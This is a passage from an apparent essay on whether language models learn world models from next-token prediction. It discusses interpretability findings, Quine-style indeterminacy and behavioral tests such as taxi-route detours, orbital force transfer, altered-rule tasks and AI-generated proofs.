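Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few active "features". One feature became active when the model processed pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge or text about it in any of several languages. Only that bridge produced the feature's highest levels of activity. When the researchers increased its activity, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every conversation. For example, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked which food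 at McDonald's had the most calories.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether such features are the model's own or partly products of the autoencoder.

The evidence for principled understanding includes "grokking," in which a network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. After much more training, it fairly suddenly starts to get the new ones right, and by some measures its internal complexity falls at the same time. We would expect this from the argument from compression, since a short rule has replaced a long list of memorized answers. But researchers have mostly seen grokking in small networks trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text only a few times.

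Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models have forms of understanding radically different from ours, because a model may run several mechanisms for the same task side by side. Othello-GPT's late-game shortcuts would be an example. Such a mixture can still count as understanding by the functional standard, but it makes it harder to predict which questions the model will get right.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025, traces the whole computation that a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The text doesn't state the width, which is a fact about how someone laid out the page, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. It also has to count the characters in the current line, although it reads tokens, and judge whether the next word will fit.

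The researchers found that the model represents the count as a position along a curve in its internal activity. Some of its attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens, turn this curve in a way that reveals how close the line is to its limit. When the researchers altered these internal states, the predictions changed accordingly. As with the sentiment neuron, the model recovered a hidden cause of the text, and here researchers can also say how the model uses it. But line width is a very simple cause, and the model had received further training after learning to predict text.

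Researchers now seem unlikely to trace every skill of a large model in this way. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how networks work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, though it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard. One of the team's methods lists the concepts active at a middle layer by measuring how small changes there would affect later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

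Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some researchers still seek a fuller account. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most individual neurons are understandable even in the largest models, and that researchers were wrong to think networks mix unrelated concepts. But nobody can yet say how much of a large model's accuracy comes from modeling the sources of text and how much comes from narrow rules.

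### Does looking inside answer Quine?

Quine's linguist had only behavior as evidence, whereas Lewis's method of interpretation, which Chalmers applies to AI, starts from all the physical facts about a system. Chalmers would like to use a network's weights and activity for "thought logging," an ongoing record of what the system believes and wants.

Examining a network's internals can settle some disputes that its behavior leaves open. Changing one disc in Othello-GPT's internal board model leads it to predict legal moves for the changed board, even when no legal game could reach that position. A stored list of continuations wouldn't explain this. Quine, however, thought that several translations would fit even all the physical facts, and recent work on small networks gives his view some support.

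Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched small trained networks for explanations of their behavior and found many incompatible ones that passed strict causal tests. Different parts of the same network could each account for its behavior perfectly, and the same part could fit several algorithms, much as one can read the same electronic gate as "and" or as "or."

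Some of these conflicts may be harmless. If a network does the same calculation in two places, an explanation that mentions only one of them is incomplete rather than false. In other cases, two explanations describe different algorithms in the same place. Chomsky's objection that Quine had described only ordinary underdetermination is harder to make here, because the explanations still conflict when we know the whole mechanism, including every weight.

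Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined one of the standard causal tests. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a rule for finding its variables in the network's activity. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies the supposed value of a variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues showed that this test is uninformative if the rule can be arbitrarily complicated. With complicated enough rules, the output changed as expected over 80 percent of the time even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The result resembles Newman's objection to Russell.

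One remedy is to allow only simple rules, such as the linear maps that Shai and colleagues used, but whether a rule is simple depends on what one is looking for. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe works well when pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours" but badly when they are labeled "black" and "white." Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of the physical world with a neuron that encodes the squared distance between two objects. This looks like an indirect way to represent distance, unless we regard squared distance as the more natural quantity because it appears in Newton's law of gravity. They say that what counts as natural may be "in the eye of the beholder," which is the difficulty Lewis hoped to avoid with his natural properties.

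None of this casts much doubt on functional understanding. Both readings of the electronic gate give the same output voltage for every input. Likewise, two researchers who describe Othello-GPT's board in different terms can agree about which changes to the model's activity will lead to which moves.

Agreeing about the mechanism doesn't settle what its internal states refer to. If we rotate an Othello board by half a turn, A4 ends up where H5 was. The four starting discs look the same as before, and every legal game is still legal. We could therefore say that the internal state we took to represent A4 really represents H5, and reinterpret all the others in the same way. Every successful intervention would fit this reading equally well. Most of Quine's proxy functions require strange relations, but this reading doesn't, because squares that were in a line are still in a line.

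Only something outside the network could rule out the turned board. For the championship games, that might be their history, because players put discs on particular squares and someone recorded the squares' names. The 20 million random games had no physical board, only a set of numbers in a computer's memory, and a programmer chose which of them to call A4.

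## What behaviour could separate understanding from good prediction?

Researchers can't yet tell most of what a large model has learned by examining its internal states, so they usually judge it by its behaviour. Two systems that give the same answers on a test get the same score, however different they are inside. A test can separate a system with the right model of a subject from one without it only if it includes cases where the two would answer differently.

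Familiar cases often don't separate understanding from good prediction. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of the game Connect Four. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. On a test that checks one move at a time, it would score almost as well as a program that counts the disks.

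A longer test would expose it. Suppose the first column holds 700 disks on one board and 600 on another, and the other columns are nearly empty. The same 300-move sequences are legal on both boards, but only the second board has room for 301 more disks in the first column. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states of such a system, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long and may never occur in ordinary play.

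### Is the right pattern of behavior enough?

Some philosophers think that the right pattern of behavior is enough for a system to have beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, a system has these states if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behavior well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald say that a good explanation should make accurate predictions, cover a wide range of circumstances and be easy to use.

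On this view, a person can want coffee because knowing that they want it lets us easily predict a good deal about them, and physics would be hopeless for the purpose. An apple doesn't want to fall, because we could only work out when it "wants" to from the law of gravity, which is already a better way to predict the fall. Lederman and Mahowald think language models are more like the person. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may add that Lu reads French and holds office hours. An explanation from the network's weights would be complete but unusable, but we can predict much of what the model will write by saying that it believes Lu is a history professor.

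The rival view compares a language model to a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people wrote and has no beliefs of its own. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism and partly defend it. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because the original did, and they argue that new sentences from a model can inherit their meaning similarly.

The chains of earlier use that Mandelkern and Linzen rely on can't explain how a new name refers. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the person under it. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight," who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald also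 imagine a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

They consider four ways in which human intentions might supply the reference:

- The people who gave feedback during later training might supply it, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without such training could coin names too.
- The developers might supply it, but two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and its words would hardly mean something in one case and nothing in the other.
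- The person who wrote the prompt might supply it, but a random process could produce the same prompt by chance.
- The reader might supply it, but readers could also learn about the weather from a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and always comes before rain, and the croak isn't a word.

But if models do have intentions, standard theories of naming cover these cases. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models have intentions. They don't think it shows that models are conscious, and they have some sympathy for the reply that the new names don't refer.

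An advantage of testing behavior with a coined name is that the training text contains no uses of it to copy. One description is a weak test, though, because Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and died in the same purge. A questioner would have to ask more, such as where Marion Starlight was born, and see whether the answers still fit Robespierre.

Further answers would not rule out Quine's alternative readings. A proxy function that changes what "Robespierre" refers to will also change what "Marion Starlight" refers to. An interpretationist can say that the usual reading is easier to use and therefore explains more, but that again makes reference depend on what suits the interpreter.

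Critics of interpretationism think that how a system produces its behavior also matters. Chen and colleagues contrast accounts that base understanding on abilities with accounts that base it on what a system has inside. The second kind draws support from two thought experiments. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, and Ned Block's machine answers from stored conversations. An interpretationist must either credit Block's machine with beliefs or count its inner workings among the things to explain.

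Functional understanding means having and using a model, so it belongs partly to the second kind of account. Behavior is therefore evidence of understanding but doesn't constitute it. That evidence can still be very good, because nobody can build Block's lookup table.

### Taxi routes without a map

Vafa and colleagues built their main test from records of taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the street map as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW." The researchers trained transformers to predict the next item in these sequences, without giving them the map.

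One model was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third on 91 million random walks. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, at least 96 percent of each model's routes really existed, and 97 percent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly every predicted next turn was legal.

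To test for a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues took two taxi routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are possible after either route, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones after both. The three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 out of 1 on this test. They were also tested on distinguishing routes that ended in different places, which the random-walk model did almost perfectly and the other two did poorly.

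The researchers also drew the map implied by routes from the random-walk model. It included streets labeled northwest that ran east, and flyovers that don't exist. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much more like the real map of Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just occasional slips.

Then they added detours. At each turn there was a fixed chance that a random legal turn would replace the model's choice. This table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid:

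| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest on altered maps | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The first row suggests that the model rarely recovered from even one detour, though someone with a street map could do so easily. Sequences in that training set average about 40 tokens. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would contain at least one, and about a third of the routes did fail.

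Li and colleagues' Othello networks differed in the same way. When Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves on them, the network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Random data include many odd positions that sensible drivers and players avoid.

### Losing one's place on a good map

The random-walk model had a much better map than its routes suggested. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal states with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of the intersections. They also replaced the internal code for the taxi's position with the code for another intersection, one move from the destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they tested, the model then usually chose the correct move from the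 new position.

The model's errors came from failures to track its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes, and on long journeys the signal for the true position can become so weak that the code for another intersection interferes. Typical training walks began about nine moves from the destination, but half the test routes had to cover at least 32 moves. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout each journey, the share of routes with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

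Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 of the pairs of routes that should have had the same continuations. The model had located both routes at the correct intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. A model can therefore fail a behavioral test for more than one reason, and this one did not fail for lack of a coherent map. But they found no comparable map in the other two models, where only 13 and 17 percent of intersections met the same standard. Models that predict the next turn almost perfectly can thus differ in whether they have learned the city's layout. This counts against premise 5 of the prediction argument, that ordinary training finds a model of the source once the loss is low enough.

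Changes in training also help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random walks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. The added task encourages a transformer to summarize its route so far, even though it can look back at every earlier turn. With a 75 percent chance of a detour, 95 percent of this model's routes were valid, compared with 85 percent for ordinary next-token training. A model trained to predict several turns ahead also reached 95 percent. All three models made six passes through the data instead of one, so short training may have caused some of the original failure. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports similar gains from combining these two ideas.

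### From Kepler to Newton

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Newton's laws made it possible to work out the forces as well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would make the same advance. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

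They then trained it briefly on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet, and gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points on the planet's orbit. A network that already used Newton's law should have filled in the rest, but its predictions were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits the predicted forces. For one sample of systems, the program found that the forces were proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. For other samples it found different formulas, none of them resembling Newton's m₁m₂/r². The program did find the correct law from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

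The comparison between solar systems is hard because the force depends on the planet's mass, which has very little effect on its path. A network can therefore predict paths well with little information about the mass. But the mass is constant throughout one orbit, so missing this information can't explain why the network also did badly within single orbits.

The network had little need for Newton's law to predict the orbits in its data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse, and Kepler's geometry was enough to predict its path. In the real solar system, small departures from an ellipse reveal other bodies, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846 from its effect on Uranus. A sufficiently accurate predictor of real orbits would need to account for that pull.

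In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that small changes in design affect which kind of model a network learns. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so their network had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added random noise during training. Networks that could use the last 100 positions learned the measurements of the ellipse, while those that could use only the last two learned the forces. Simple probes recovered these quantities with an R² of about 0.998 and 0.999 respectively.

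The networks with the long context, which had learned Kepler's ellipses, made the better predictions, which is hard to square with the claim that greater accuracy brings deeper understanding. These networks could average over many noisy positions, which helps when a planet is on a steady orbit. If something knocked the planet off course, the old positions would make their predictions worse, whereas a network that used only two positions would recover after two steps. Liu and colleagues expect the networks that learned forces to predict unfamiliar cases better, but they relied on probes and did not run a transfer test.

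Researchers can also teach a network the physics directly. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a next-token predictor of orbits to also report each planet's angular momentum, and its forecasts improved. They warn that a network may report a physical quantity more accurately without becoming more reliable over long periods. Such labels also give the network part of what it was supposed to discover, so the experiment is evidence that transformers can use this knowledge but provides little evidence about whether they would learn it from prediction alone.

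### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Nobody knows exactly which cases are familiar to a large language model. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. A model may do well on a test because its training text contained similar questions. The best remedy is to control that text. For example, researchers trained models only on sentences whose verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the two, in sentences they could not have copied.

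When researchers can't control the training text, they can alter a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on adding in base nine, where 27 + 62 is 100, and on judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The models mostly did better than chance on the altered versions but much worse than on the usual ones. This suggests a mixture of general methods and habits that depend on the usual case. People are also slower and less accurate in base nine, so doing worse on an altered version doesn't show that a system lacks a general method.

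Vafa and colleagues found something similar in 2024 with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about what could follow, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

These models are long outdated, and systems that now prove new theorems are unlikely to struggle with base-nine arithmetic. The method still works, but researchers need to keep inventing new alterations because published ones end up in later training text. In 2026, Millière and Buckner still regarded failure after superficial changes as a reason to doubt that a model has grasped a task's structure.

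### Definitions without applications

In the best-known example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed an ABAB poem with a line that didn't rhyme. It then correctly identified the mistake.

Short exams work for people because there are only so many ways in which people misunderstand a concept, so a few good questions can rule them all out. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding the concept. The models in the study defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly about 94 percent of the time, but they often failed to identify, write or edit examples of the same concepts.

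The results are less dramatic than the name suggests. The reported failure rate for picking out examples was 55 percent on a scale where random guessing counts as 100 percent, so the models got roughly 27 percent of the examples wrong. Many students can also recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. As Millière and Buckner point out, a system may have an ability and fail for some unrelated reason. For instance, rhyme is unusually hard for a language model because it receives tokens, not sounds. The taxi model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position, and a language model may likewise have learned a concept without always applying it.

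Still, a correct definition is good evidence that a person will apply the concept correctly, but weaker evidence that a model will. Researchers can address this by testing definitions and applications together, over many concepts.

### Facts that no document states

A system with a model of its subject should also be able to work out facts that its training text implies but never states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by further training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents giving the distances from "City 50337" to known cities. No document named the city or gave more than a fragment of the evidence. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. In another test, models trained only on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could often define the function f.

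The models could have lowered the loss by memorizing each distance separately, but they found the one hidden fact that explained all the distances, as Sutskever's argument from compression predicts. This kind of inference was unreliable, though, especially with smaller models and more complicated hidden facts. Both models had also learned a lot about Paris beforehand, so they only had to connect a new name to it.

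Models often fail at other inferences that look easier. Training a model on "Tom's parent is Mary" may not teach it that Mary's child is Tom. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) studied such failures in artificial worlds of 1,024 states. In one, the action R always undoes the action L, so if L leads from state 2 to state 1, R must lead from 1 to 2. The training data omitted some transitions that a learner could infer this way. Networks trained to predict each next state learned the transitions they saw but got under 1 percent of the missing ones right.

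A different way of presenting the same paths raised this to 96 percent for several kinds of rule. Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states, so that a network had to predict where two actions in a row would lead. They explain the difference with a simplified network in which each state s is a vector x and each action a matrix M. The network reads off the next state from

U M x

where U is another matrix. If we multiply every M by an invertible matrix G and multiply U by its inverse, the two cancel and every one-step prediction stays the same:

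(U G⁻¹)(G M) x = U M x

The single-step loss therefore can't favor matrices for L and R that undo each other. When the network predicts the result of two actions without seeing the middle state, it computes U M(R) M(L) x. The same change now leaves a G between M(R) and M(L), which generally alters the predictions, so the loss can favor matrices that combine correctly.

The effect also appeared in language models. They learned to infer grandparents from training on sentences that left out the middle person, such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera," but not from sentences that included that person, such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera." With articles written in natural prose, models of 4 to 14 billion parameters reached 81 percent with the first phrasing and 0 percent with the second. Neither phrasing taught them to infer a child from a parent.

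Both groups of language models learned by next-token prediction, so whether a model draws such conclusions must also depend on something besides the objective, including what the text leaves out. This partly supports Sutskever, since writers constantly skip steps that they expect readers to supply, and a model must supply them too to predict what comes next. But where the text spells everything out, training on prediction does little to make a network learn the rule behind it.

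### The proofs of autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about which optimization problems have good approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. According to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

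No training text contained these proofs, so the systems could not have recalled them. The systems arguably recombined known ideas, as human mathematicians also do. Much of what we mean by understanding mathematics is choosing which ideas to combine and seeing what follows from them over a long argument. By the functional standard, the proofs are strong evidence that some AI systems understand mathematics.

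Results from systems that developers also train with rewards are weaker evidence about next-token prediction. In mathematics, for example, a program can check the answers. Even if the rewards only redistribute probability among continuations that the base model already allowed, that is little evidence of how much training on prediction contributed, because a base model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible string, including every short enough proof. To separate the two contributions, researchers would have to test the base model before the reward training.

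The proofs are also little evidence of understanding causes in the physical world, which Sutton thought we have to learn about from experience. They don't answer Quine's argument either, because Lean checks whether each step follows from the axioms, not which objects the axioms are about. A valid proof about the natural numbers holds whether the numbers are taken to be von Neumann's sets or Zermelo's.

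### What each test could show

Passing many different tests is much better evidence than passing one, because a collection of narrow rules would have to include the right rule for each of them. No number of such tests would exclude Quine's proxy functions, which preserve every correct answer. Adding a camera and an arm wouldn't help, since a robot that fetches a rabbit also fetches its ears and brings about whatever the shifted reading requires. The last column gives rival readings that would survive each test:

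| Test | What success would show | What it would leave open | Rival readings that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| More text of a familiar kind | Good prediction in common cases | Whether the system uses a general model or many narrow rules | All of Quine's |
| Detours and odd positions | The system keeps track of the situation in unusual cases | How it would do if the map itself changed | Those that reassign intersections and streets together |
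| Transfer to a new quantity, such as force | Knowledge that serves more than one task | How much the system learned from the new examples | Theories that agree on every measurement; proxy functions |
| Altered rules | A method that doesn't depend on the usual case | Whether the altered version was in the training text | Those that shift the old and new rules together |
| Defining a concept, then applying it | The definition guides the system's use of the concept | Whether it does so for concepts nobody tested | Those that shift the definition and the examples together |
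| Coining a name and keeping to it | The system can follow a new convention | Whether it has an intention to refer | Those that shift the new name along with the old one |
| Inferring unstated facts | The system combines facts that no document combined | Whether ordinary text teaches this reliably | Those that shift "City 50337" along with "Paris" |
| Predicting untried interventions on an unfamiliar system | A causal model of that system, at least implicit in the answers | What form the model takes inside | Putnam's cats and cherries, which agree in every possible situation |
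| Proving a new theorem | Reasoning that goes beyond recall | What prediction contributed and what rewards did | Any objects that satisfy the axioms |
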